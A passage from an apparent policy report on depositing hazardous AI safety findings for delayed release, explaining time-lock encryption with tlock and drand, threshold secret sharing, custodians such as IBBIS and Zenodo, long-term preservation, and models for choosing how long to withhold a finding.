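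Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were best suited to delays of under a month and preferred trusted agents when the timing had to be precise. MIT has nevertheless set a new puzzle to replace LCS35. It requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a 3,072-bit n, according to ScienceBlogs (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, but the transcript of Rivest's talk gives a target of 50.

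### Splitting a key among trustees

May's "five pieces out of eight" can be achieved with a method Shamir published in 1979, now the standard form of threshold secret sharing. Simply cutting the key into pieces would not work, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the rest useless. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The depositor chooses a curve whose height at x = 0 is the key, and gives each trustee the curve's height at a different point.

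Suppose the key is 9, and the depositor wants any three of five trustees to be able to rebuild it. Three points determine a parabola, so she picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and uses

f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17).

The prime 17 keeps every value between 0 and 16. For a real key the prime would have dozens of digits. The trustees receive these shares:

| Trustee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
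| Share | 15 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

To recover f(0), the trustees multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights depend only on which trustees take part. Trustee i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j. For trustees 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so they compute 3×15 − 3×8 + 1×5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. Trustees 3, 4 and 5 have weights 10, −15 and 6, so they compute 10×5 − 15×6 + 6×11 = 26, which gives the same remainder.

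Two trustees who combine their points learn nothing about the key. For each possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one curve of this kind passes through both points, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. A faster computer cannot narrow them down. Secret sharing therefore does not weaken over time, although the cipher that protects the file may.

Over a long period, an attacker could steal the shares by breaking into one holder after another, a danger the cryptographer Amir Herzberg raised in a message that May quoted in 1995. The trustees can guard against this by refreshing the shares from time to time. They jointly switch to a new random curve that has the same height at zero, and old shares are useless in combination with new ones. They must also destroy the old shares, since any three of those would still give the key.

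### Locking a file to a future date

Rivest and colleagues also designed a service that would not have to store anything for its users. An agent would publish a public key for every future date at the start and release each matching private key when its date arrived. Depositors could then lock files to a date without contacting the agent. Rivest and colleagues estimated that one key a day for fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes.

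Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler eliminate the list in *tlock*, a time-lock encryption system that uses the date as the public key. The private keys come from drand, a network that publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals for uses such as lotteries. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other bodies, runs drand. Each published number is a digital signature on the current round number. The operators make the signature together, and each holds one share of a signing key that no single computer has ever held whole.

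The arithmetic uses points on an elliptic curve, which people can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Going backwards, from the multiplied point to the multiplier, is infeasible on an ordinary computer as far as anyone has publicly shown. Let s be the network's secret key and G a fixed point that everyone knows. The network's public key is P = sG. A hash function H₁ turns the round number ρ into another point, and when that round arrives the network publishes the signature

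π = sH₁(ρ).

Each operator multiplies H₁(ρ) by its own share of s. Combining the results with the same kind of weights that rebuilt the number 9 produces the signature π without assembling s.

tlock also needs a *pairing*, a function e that takes two points and lets multipliers move outside: e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)ᵃᵇ. The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit so that doing it twice with the same string restores the original. H₂, H₃ and H₄ are more hash functions. To lock a key K until round ρ, the depositor picks a random string σ and computes

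- r = H₃(σ, K)
- U = rG
- V = σ ⊕ H₂(e(P, H₁(ρ))ʳ)
- W = K ⊕ H₄(σ)

She publishes U, V and W and keeps r and σ secret. Once the network has published π, anyone can compute

- σ = V ⊕ H₂(e(U, π))
- K = W ⊕ H₄(σ)

and confirm that nobody has altered the ciphertext by checking that U = H₃(σ, K)G.

Decryption works because both sides reach the same value by different routes:

e(P, H₁(ρ))ʳ = e(G, H₁(ρ))ʳˢ = e(U, π).

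The depositor can compute it in advance because she chose r. A reader doesn't have r, so he can't compute it until π becomes public on the set date.

The depositor encrypts her paper and data with an ordinary cipher and uses tlock only on the short key, so the size of the deposit does not affect the tlock step. In tests on a desktop computer, the slowest operation took 38 milliseconds.

#### Finding the round

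Quicknet, drand's current network for time locks, publishes one signature per round, every three seconds. Five years of 365.25 days contain 157,788,000 seconds, so a five-year lock must be set to the round 52,596,000 rounds ahead.

The depositor finds the round number by counting from quicknet's first round. Garaga, a software library that checks drand signatures, lists the time of that round as 1,692,803,367 seconds on the standard Unix clock, which is the afternoon of 23 August 2023. Round 35,319,412 falls at 00:00 Universal Time on 1 January 2027. A five-year lock made at that moment would use round 87,915,412, due at 06:00 on 1 January 2032. It is due at 06:00 rather than midnight because the calculation uses an average year of 365.25 days.

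#### What the lock leaves unchecked

Until the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the ciphertext contains a finding, a blank page or a key that decrypts nothing. Rivest and colleagues gave the same warning about their own service. A reviewer who has already read the paper can check the contents before then. The depositor shows the reviewer σ and K, and the reviewer repeats the calculation to confirm that it produces the published U, V and W. The reviewer then decrypts the file with K and compares the result with the paper.

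Software researchers can already lock vulnerability reports until a set date. drand's *Timelock Encryption* lists responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities among the uses of its system and points to timevault, a web application for locking such reports.

### How the network can fail

tlock replaces trust in a custodian with trust that enough of the network's operators will stay honest, and that enough will stay in operation.

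#### Opening early

When quicknet started, any 12 of its 22 nodes could produce a signature. If the operators of 12 nodes colluded, they could also compute every future signature and open every time-locked file immediately. drand (2023) acknowledged that anyone who obtains enough shares at any one time can do this offline, so the public might never find out. Some of the 18 organisations that ran the first 22 nodes had more than one, so as few as eight could have held the necessary 12.

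The operators refresh their shares. Cloudflare, a League member, notes that this lets the network add and remove members while keeping the same public key, so a document locked for a long time can still be unlocked on its date after the membership changes. But the secret stays the same too, so the lock's security depends on former members having deleted their old shares.

In February 2025 a League member found a software mistake that could have let one dishonest operator recover the entire signing key without colluding with the others. The mistake dated from June 2024. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, reports that the developers began distributing a repair the day after the discovery. He is confident that nobody used the flaw on any major drand network, because the other operators would have noticed the attack. The developers had reviewed every line and commissioned an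 audit of the cryptographic changes, but the mistake was in a separate rewrite of about 70,000 lines.

#### Never opening

With a threshold of 12 out of 22, the network stops if 11 nodes go offline for good. The League could also shut it down deliberately. According to drand, the members would then delete their keys, and any document locked until a later date would stay locked until somebody can break the cryptography.

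The first users nearly ended up with files that could never be unlocked. The League launched a network called fastnet on 1 March 2023, and drand then announced that time-lock encryption was ready for general use. Four months later, the League decided to retire fastnet because its signatures did not quite follow a technical standard. The fault posed no security risk, but correcting it required a new network with a new public key. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, warned that nobody would be able to decrypt a file locked to a date after the shutdown. Depositors would have to lock such files again on the new network, quicknet. drand could not contact them directly, because anyone can use the public key without registering.

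The League first planned to close fastnet in December 2023. drand later told the remaining users to move by 31 October 2024, still only 20 months after the launch. Meanwhile, the League cut the number of nodes running fastnet from 21 to 14 and the number needed for a signature from 11 to 8, which made the files still locked there easier to open early.

A depositor can guard against the network's retirement by leaving a second copy of the key with trustees. Someone must then watch the network's announcements and, if necessary, ask the trustees to rebuild the key and lock it again elsewhere.

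#### Who runs it now

Quicknet is still in service. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, the League of Entropy has 15 independent organisations, though the count may be out of date. Protocol Labs, which had looked after drand for four years, moved the team into a separate business called Randamu, according to drand's announcement. A grant page for the League lists maintenance and a refresh of the shares in every quarter of 2026.

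The service is free to use, so it needs funding from sources such as the grant. McClurg wrote in 2025 that the developers hoped to raise money for more security audits and had been unable to fund a bug bounty. The network has run reliably for several years, which makes it a reasonable choice for an eighteen-month lock, but a twenty-year lock would depend on an organisation that has existed for only about seven years.

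### How long ciphers can be trusted

A time lock is also useless if somebody can break the encryption before the date. Gailly and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could break both the signatures and the encryption in tlock, and Google's withheld circuits suggest that such a machine would need far fewer qubits than researchers previously thought. An attacker who worked out s from the network's public key could produce every signature, past and future, and would not need to break files one at a time. A quantum computer could also factor the n in a time-lock puzzle.

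Attacks can also improve without quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing.

The more damaging result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In about 60 hours, the model found the attack, which halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and HAWK was not yet in use.

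The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for files and internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unbroken, and even the seven-round version is safe in practice, because the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. A depositor who encrypts one package once gives an attacker no chance to do this.

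For a depositor, these results favour the older design. AES has lost very little security in 25 years of scrutiny, while HAWK, a new design, lost a great deal in a weekend's worth of computing. Moving a deposit to the newest quantum-resistant method could therefore replace a known weakness with an unknown one. Encrypting the key with an established method and then encrypting the result with a newer one is safer, because an attacker has to break both.

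#### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not describe the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended moving quickly.

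The next day, Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher who had been part of the Cryptophage team, made a more specific claim. Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that he believes AI has found a faster attack on elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He thinks it threatens BLS12-381, the curve that drand uses, even more than Bitcoin's curve. Nobody has published such an attack. Drake called his figures "speculative best guesses", and the cryptographer Jonas Nick called the evidence "very thin".

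The claim may well be wrong, but depositors should plan before they find out. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to open later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), and they can simply download a time-locked file from a public website. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the real measure of readiness is now agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another. A bank can re-encrypt its records when a cipher weakens, and a depositor can re-encrypt a file that only a custodian holds, but she cannot re-encrypt copies that strangers have downloaded. Until the new discoveries are public, a depositor whose file describes a serious hazard should not publish it with only tlock protecting it.

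### Combining a date with an event

The research group in the earlier example wanted its deposit to open when every company had replaced the faulty test or after eighteen months, whichever came first. It can build both conditions into the locks.

To make the deposit open at the event or the date, whichever comes first, the group encrypts two copies of the file's key K separately, so that decrypting either copy recovers K. Decrypting the first requires a key that the five trustees hold in shares, which they combine when the event occurs. The second is a tlock ciphertext for a round eighteen months away.

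To keep the deposit closed until both the date and the event have passed, the group encrypts K twice, first to the date with tlock and then with the trustees' key. Readers need the trustees to remove the outer layer and the network to remove the inner one. The trustees can't open the deposit before the date, but it stays closed if the event never happens.

The group can also combine the two arrangements by encrypting one copy of K under both the trustees' key and a six-month lock, and another copy under an eighteen-month lock alone. The trustees can then agree to open the deposit any time from month 6, and it opens without them by month 18.

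| Arrangement | Event in month 3 | Event in month 14 | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies: trustees, or an 18-month lock | Month 3 | Month 14 | Month 18 |
| Nested: trustees and a 6-month lock | Month 6 | Month 14 | Never |
| Nested copy plus a separate 18-month copy | Month 6 | Month 14 | Month 18 |

These times assume that every lock works. If locks can fail, separate copies make both eventual release and an early leak more likely, while nesting makes both less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each lock has a 5% chance of breaking early and a 10% chance of never opening, and that the failures are independent. With two separate copies, the chance of an early leak is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, but the chance that neither ever opens is only 1%. With nesting, an early leak requires both locks to break early, a 0.25% chance, but the document stays locked if either lock never opens,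 a 19% chance.

A depositor could reduce both risks by splitting K into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and locking each share with a different time service. With the same invented figures, the chance that the document leaks early is about 0.7%, and the chance that it never unlocks is about 2.8%. Rivest and colleagues suggested an arrangement of this kind in 1996. However, it requires several independent services, and Gailly and colleagues knew of no working version of an earlier design by Michael Rabin and Christopher Thorpe.

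Gailly and colleagues note that a network's operators could also sign the description of a condition instead of a round number, and release that signature only once the condition holds. Randamu has since opened a test network for locks that depend on real-world events, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Randamu Launches "drand dcrypt" Testnet*. This method suits conditions that a computer can check, such as an account balance. No computer can reliably check whether several companies have stopped using a faulty test, so somebody would have to tell the network, and the depositor would still need trustees.

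### Why nobody can recall a published lock

Once a tlock ciphertext is public, the depositor can shorten the delay by publishing the key, but she cannot lengthen it, because anyone who saved the ciphertext can still open it on the original date even if she posts a new version locked to a later one. Gailly and colleagues treat this as part of the definition, writing that after the chosen time "even the encryptor cannot prevent decryption".

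The operators of drand cannot keep just one file closed past its date. They do not know which files depend on a given round, and the same signature opens all of them. They would have to withhold that round's signature from everyone, including the Filecoin storage network, which relies on drand to operate. They would also have to withhold it permanently, because the file would still open if the signature were published late.

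A depositor who fears suppression wants the file to open on the set date whatever the laboratory's owners decide, and it will, as long as the network is running and someone has kept the ciphertext.

A fixed release date is a drawback when the hazard lasts longer than expected. Suppose that in month 17 one company still uses the faulty test and needs eight more weeks to replace it. If the trustees alone could open the deposit, they could agree to wait. With a published eighteen-month lock, the method becomes public while that company is still exposed, and the group can only warn it again.

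The group could keep some control by publishing the time-locked key but leaving the encrypted file with the library. In month 18 everyone would have the key, but the library could still hold back the file for eight weeks. It would have to delay openly, since anyone could ask why a deposit with a public key was still closed. But the library could also hold back the file for a bad reason, or lose it.

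Information that stays dangerous, such as help with building a weapon, should never go into a published lock at all.

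## Who can hold a deposit, and how is it preserved?

A time lock is useless unless someone keeps the file, and a file too hazardous to post publicly needs a custodian anyway. Besides the learned academies, several kinds of institution already keep material for later release, though none specialises in AI safety.

| Custodian | What it accepts | How long it keeps it | Who can read it before release | What triggers release |
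|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Research files, normally up to 50 GB a record | As long as CERN runs the service | The depositor, anyone the depositor admits, and administrators | A date the depositor chooses |
| Open Science Framework | Study plans; it is phasing out new files | Indefinitely if public; it expects to remove private projects | The depositor and collaborators | A date up to four years away |
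| CLOCKSS and Portico | Journals and books, from their publishers | Indefinitely | Archive staff | The work disappears from the publisher's site |
| Software escrow agents | Source code and other digital material, under contract | As long as somebody pays | The agent's staff, if they test it | An event named in the contract |
| IBBIS | Restricted biological data and code | In perpetuity, if its endowment lasts | Researchers it has vetted | A decision that the risk has fallen |

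### Research repositories

Scientists who want to delay the release of data usually use a repository, an online archive that gives each upload a permanent address. Many repositories offer an embargo, which UCSB Research Data Services' *Data Embargoes* (2026) describes as a "timed lock". The public can find the record but can't download the files until a set date. The embargo is only a setting on the repository's website, so an administrator or an intruder could still read the files unless the depositor had encrypted them. The title and description are public from the start and can give away an idea.

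Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets depositors choose the length of an embargo and opens the files automatically when it ends, according to Harvard Medical School. This protects against forgetfulness, which kept the Royal Society's envelopes shut for so long, but not against suppression by the depositor. Zenodo's help page *Can I restrict the visibility of my record?* (2026) explains that depositors can hide their files at any time. They can also delete a record without asking during its first 30 days, and later if Zenodo's staff accept their reasons, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo introduces a new way to manage and correct published records*. Zenodo replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" page. A laboratory that wanted to bind itself would therefore have to let somebody else open the account.

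Some repositories do not release deposits automatically when an embargo ends. Samvera's *Embargoes and leases*, a manual for software that university libraries use, states that someone has to deactivate the embargo by hand. At DataverseNO, a Norwegian repository, the release date is hard to change, according to a post in the discussion *Policy/guidelines for embargo or restrict*. A depositor who chooses a university library should ask whether its embargoes end automatically and how hard the release date is to change.

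The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free service from the American non-profit Center for Open Science, was another obvious choice until it stopped accepting new projects on 16 November 2026. Existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. According to the Center's *OSF is Changing*, the organisation expects to remove private projects eventually, with 12 months' notice, and would have had to raise $4–5 million a year to keep the service as it was.

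OSF still registers study plans. A researcher can keep a registration private for up to four years, after which it becomes public (OSF, *Account and Security FAQ’s*). The researcher can also withdraw it, which removes the contents but leaves the title, the contributors' names and any reason given (OSF, *Withdraw a Registration*). A registration is therefore a poor place for the deposit itself, though it can reasonably hold a public notice and a hash.

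OSF's *Getting Started FAQ’s* describes a $400,000 fund, enough for more than 50 years of read access if the organisation had to cut back or close. Public projects will stay online, but the organisation is ending the private storage a depositor needs, even though it is remaining in business. An agreement with a custodian should therefore specify where the deposit goes if the custodian drops the service, as well as what happens if it closes.

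### Dark archives

University libraries mostly rent access to electronic journals, so they can lose the back issues when a publisher fails. The non-profit archives CLOCKSS and Portico guard against this by keeping copies that stay closed until a trigger event, usually when the publisher goes out of business, stops publishing the title, withdraws the back issues, or has a long website outage.

*Graft*, a journal on organ and cell transplantation, was one of the first to need an archive to release its back issues. SAGE stopped publishing it in 2003 and later decided to take it offline. In 2008 CLOCKSS made the back issues free to everyone, from servers at Stanford and Edinburgh. Portico also had a copy and opened it to the libraries that support Portico. The two archives gave access to different groups after the same event, so a deposit agreement needs to specify who receives the material as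 well as when.

SAGE did not have to do anything for the journal to reappear, because publishers give the archives permission in advance. A depositor should likewise give the custodian permission to publish in advance. Otherwise the custodian might be able to decrypt a paper in ten years and still have no right to publish it.

Neither archive is likely to accept a sealed AI finding. They take scholarly works from publishers and release them only if the public copy is lost, and a sealed finding has never had a public copy. Their material is also harmless, so they have had to protect it against loss much more than theft.

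### Software escrow agents

Commercial escrow agents have experience keeping secrets. Suppose a hospital depends on a program whose source code, the form that programmers can read and change, belongs to a small software company. The hospital worries that the company will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to repair the program. The hospital and the company sign a contract with an agent, and the company sends the agent the source code for each new version. If the company fails or stops maintaining the program, the hospital asks the agent for the code.

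Before handing over the deposit, the agent normally notifies the software company, which has a short period, often ten working days, to object. If the company objects, the agent waits for the two sides to agree or for an arbitrator or court to decide. This is fair to a solvent company whose customer is trying to get its code for nothing, but an AI laboratory that wanted to suppress a finding could use the same procedure to delay its release.

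In software escrow, the agent releases the code to the customer, usually under terms that keep it confidential. A depositor who wants publication would have to name a beneficiary with a duty to publish, such as a university library, and set a release condition that is hard to dispute, the easiest being a fixed date. The depositor should also pay all fees through the backstop date in advance, because agents can end a contract when payments stop.

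For an extra fee, an escrow agent's engineers will check that the deposit is complete, build the program from the source code on a clean machine and see whether it runs. Customers pay for this because a deposit with a missing file may be worthless when they need it. Other custodians could offer the same service.

### The IBBIS scheme

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, has the most relevant experience as a custodian. It began work in February 2024 as the home of a shared system for screening DNA orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Since October 2025 it has also controlled access to data and code from a study led by Microsoft.

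Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch orders for the genes of dangerous proteins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that free AI tools could redesign such proteins so that the software missed their genes. They warned two of the companies privately. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the first fixes took a week or two, and that the team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how.

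The team informed the wider industry in about July 2024, once it had fixes to offer, and posted a cautious preprint that December. Reviewers at *Science* later asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The final version, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), restored much of the missing information, and the rest went to IBBIS.

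#### Tiers and vetting

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, explained on the podcast how the team decided what to restrict. For each item, they asked what someone might do with it, and whether publishing it would make that any easier than it already was with public tools. Alexanian said that this comparison let them make more of the material public. They sorted what remained into three tiers of increasing concern:

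- the redesigned protein sequences, which would save someone the trouble of running the tools;
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
- the code that runs the whole process.

Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. Alexanian said that IBBIS had borrowed from how DNA companies screen their customers and had concentrated on defining what should disqualify an applicant. Most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access, and people without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS sends its reasons to anyone it rejects and invites a reply.

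#### Money and succession

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and for running the scheme permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* does not give the size of this endowment, but compares the arrangement with Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is also endowed. An endowment suits this work better than yearly grants, since OSF's troubles show how quickly a popular service can run short of money.

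The terms also provide for declassification "when risks subside" and for handing the material to trusted organisations if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name a successor, set a date for reviewing the restrictions, or define how far the risk must fall. Unlike a deposit with a backstop date, the scheme is controlled access that may or may not end. Horvitz called it a "perpetual gatekeeping strategy", which is probably the right choice for material that may never become safe. But scientists have waited a long time under conditions like "when risks subside", and reviewing the restrictions every two years and publishing the result would take little effort.

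IBBIS is also less independent than an ideal custodian, because its technical lead helped write the paper and the depositor's employer endowed the scheme. These ties matter little for preventing misuse, which everyone involved wants to do. They would matter more if an outside scientist wanted the data to show that the study was wrong. That scientist would get written reasons for a refusal, but would have to send any complaint to the organisation that refused.

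#### Results so far

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned away, or how long a decision takes. The best evidence that the scheme is still in use is a second deposit. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reused the restricted sequences to test the repaired software further, and directs readers who want the new data to IBBIS. Its thirteen authors include all twelve from the *Science* paper, so the second deposit doesn't yet show that researchers outside that group will trust IBBIS with their findings. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other holders of hazardous data about similar arrangements.

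An access committee can last. The one that controls access to the International Cancer Genome Consortium's patient data has reviewed more than 5,500 applications in fifteen years, or about one a day, according to ICGC ARGO's *DACO 2025 Annual Report*. But that committee protects patients' privacy, so a mistake can hurt the people in the dataset, whereas one bad decision about a dangerous method could affect people who have no connection with it.

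### Keeping the file usable

Two good backups are usually enough to preserve a file for an eighteen-month deposit. Longer deposits need more care because disks fail and people forget what they were looking after.

Extra copies help most when somebody checks them. Suppose each of three libraries has a 1% chance per year of losing or ruining its copy. If nobody checks for twenty years, each copy has an 18% chance of being lost or ruined, and the chance that all three are is about 0.6%. If the libraries compare copies every year and replace any bad one, the deposit is lost only if all three fail in the same year, and the chance of that over twenty years is about one in 50,000. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they would not be if all three libraries rented storage from the same company.

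CLOCKSS keeps copies at a dozen libraries around the world, whose computers compare hashes of their files and repair any copy that differs from the others. Zenodo keeps two copies of each file on different servers and a backup about 3.5 kilometres away, and checks them with MD5. MD5 still detects accidental damage, but it no longer prevents a dishonest depositor from preparing two different files with the same hash.

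The depositor computes the hash in the public notice before encrypting the file, so a custodian that holds only the encrypted file cannot check it against that hash. The depositor should therefore also supply a hash of the encrypted file. Otherwise the custodian may not notice damage until opening day, when a single altered byte can make the decryption software reject the whole package.

Archivists normally deal with old file formats by converting them to newer ones, but they can't convert an encrypted file that they can't open. The depositor therefore has to choose formats that will probably last, such as plain text for the paper and simple tables for the results. An unencrypted note stored with the package should name the cipher and the software needed to open it. After release, an archivist who converts a file must also keep the original, because the converted version will have a different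 hash.

Experiments on AI models are harder to preserve than papers. Code may depend on particular versions of dozens of other programs, and on a type of processor that nobody will sell in fifteen years. A depositor can put the whole software environment in the package and ask a colleague to rerun the experiment from that package alone, as escrow engineers do with source code. Even then, different hardware can make a model give slightly different answers, so the package should include the original answers too.

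The model itself may be too large to deposit. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, while GPT-2 would take up about 3 GB. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo guide* gives Zenodo's ordinary limit as 50 GB a record, with a single allowance of 100 GB on request. Outside researchers who test a company's model through its website don't have the weights, and the company may withdraw the model before the deposit opens. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't oblige it to let anyone run them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model they can only reach through a company's website should ask the company for later access as part of the deposit agreement, and save complete transcripts in case it refuses.

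### Why the file and the key need different holders

In the earlier example, the research group gave the encrypted file to a library and the key to five trustees. Because the library has no key, a thief who copies its disks gets only ciphertext, and a subpoena served on the library alone would produce the same. Three trustees who conspire can rebuild the key but still need the file. If the library held both, one curious employee or one break-in could expose the finding, and the library could open the deposit whenever it liked. Separating the file from the key works only if the trustees are independent of the library and do not all share an employer.

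Losing either the file or the key destroys the deposit. The library can reduce the first risk by making more copies of the encrypted file, which adds little danger as long as the cipher remains unbroken. Copying the key would create more places to steal it from, so the group split it into shares.

Trustees can lose their shares when they die, move house or throw away old laptops. If each has a 3% chance per year of losing a share, and nobody replaces the missing ones, the chance that fewer than three of the five shares survive is about one in 1,200 over eighteen months and about 42% over twenty years. A long deposit therefore needs a yearly check, in which each trustee finds the share and confirms that it matches a hash recorded at the start. If a share is missing, the other trustees can issue a new set as long as at least three shares remain, but if they wait until only three are left, one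 more loss would make the deposit unrecoverable.

Someone must also update the encryption as the cipher ages. The custodian can encrypt the existing ciphertext again with a newer cipher, without seeing the contents. The key to this outer layer should go to the trustees, or the custodian would gain a veto over opening. The custodian then destroys every copy that lacks the new layer, including backups. On a service like Zenodo this takes time, because the service keeps monthly backups for about half a year.

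### Who could take a hazardous AI finding now?

IBBIS is the natural candidate to hold a finding about AI and biology, because it has a review committee, a source of income and some experience. Its remit does not cover jailbreaks, cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers, and its committee would need different experts to judge findings on those subjects.

Researchers with other hazardous findings would have to make their own arrangements. A software escrow agent or a willing university library could already keep the encrypted file, trustees could hold the key, and OSF or Zenodo could display the public notice. Zenodo could also hold the encrypted file if an early leak would be embarrassing but not dangerous, as with commercially sensitive results or test questions. It is poorly suited to more dangerous material because its *Terms of Use v1.3* describe it as a repository for open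 dissemination and make the uploader solely responsible for the content.

Universities also have experience with giving qualified researchers access to findings that are not yet public. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, holds data from Meta's study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. According to SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*, approved researchers can use those data only inside a "virtual data enclave", a remote computer that keeps the files on the archive's systems. An AI company could place the evidence behind a redacted safety report in a similar enclave. But researchers who want another dataset, Meta's content library, apply through Meta's own system. An AI company should not be able to choose who examines its evidence in this way.

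A custodian that never has the key needs little beyond what a good archive provides, as long as it keeps the ciphertext off the public internet and checks it for changes. A custodian that can read the finding needs many more safeguards. For sensitive biological information, the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA fact sheet 10 information security* (2026) recommends using a stand-alone computer or drive, locking it away when not in use, and storing backups securely, preferably somewhere else. It also says staff may need to track copies and should securely destroy those they no longer need. Sandia National Laboratories' *Information Security SOP Template* (2022) includes a list of people allowed to see the material, a log of those who have seen it, and a prompt to consider a declassification date.

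A stand-alone computer is enough for a paper or a set of prompts, but rerunning an experiment on a large model may require dozens of specialised processors in a data centre. A custodian would have to rent those machines, isolate them from the internet and erase them afterwards, or use the AI company's own machines, where the company could watch the work. Few university libraries could do this without a partner such as a government AI institute.

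Any of these custodians could rehearse with a harmless file before accepting a real one. The depositor would seal the file, the trustees would rebuild its key, and the custodian would publish the result. The rehearsal could reveal a missing share, an unreadable format or an embargo that nobody remembered to lift before any real research was at stake.

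## How long should a finding be held?

The research group in the earlier example set a backstop date eighteen months away. A longer delay would give the companies more time to replace the faulty test. But it would also keep the finding from researchers who could build on it, from customers who rely on the test, and from anyone who might notice that the group was wrong. In the botulinum case, secrecy probably made a mistake last longer.

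The benefit of keeping a finding secret usually shrinks as repairs spread and other people make the same discovery, but the harm continues for as long as the deposit stays shut. A depositor should therefore open it once another month of secrecy would do more harm than good. Most attempts to work out when that happens come from software security.

### Why vendors take too long

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a body such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) should keep a software flaw secret. In the model, a vendor decides when to release a patch, and a social planner, who cares about everyone's losses, decides when to publish the flaw. The vendor tends to patch later than is best for society, because working slowly saves it money while its customers bear much of the losses from any attack before the patch. The planner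 can get the vendor to patch sooner by setting an earlier publication date, because an unpatched flaw does far more damage once attackers can read about it.

A simpler version with invented costs shows the size of the effect. Suppose that finishing a patch in t days costs the vendor k/t, because rushed work is expensive, and that attacks cost customers h for every day of waiting. The total, k/t + ht, is lowest at t = √(k/h). If lost sales and a damaged reputation cost the vendor only a quarter of what its customers lose, it will minimise k/t + ht/4 and take 2√(k/h), which is twice as long. For example, the vendor will take 90 days when 45 would minimise the total cost.

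Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. But they argue for a deadline on the assumption that somebody can write a patch and will suffer if it comes late, and a deadline puts no pressure on anyone if nobody can repair the flaw.

### Who gets a head start?

Secrecy can also delay the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a company deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful AI model. If the company withholds them, a state agency may steal the model, build its own or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security staff may have to go without.

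Commey assumes that each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate publication would raise both to 100%, which is a larger increase for the defender. That doesn't by itself make publication the better choice, because it would also raise amateur attackers' chance from almost zero to 100%. A delay can stop amateurs even if it barely slows a state agency.

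A company can also give the model to chosen defenders first and publish it later. Commey counts this as a head start only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The same formula works for a sealed finding if λ is the rate at which attackers rediscover it. The table below applies the formula to two of Commey's sets of rates. In the middle column, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about thirteen. In the right-hand column, defenders take two years and attackers three months.

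| Length of the private period | Quick defenders, slow attackers | Slow defenders, quick attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
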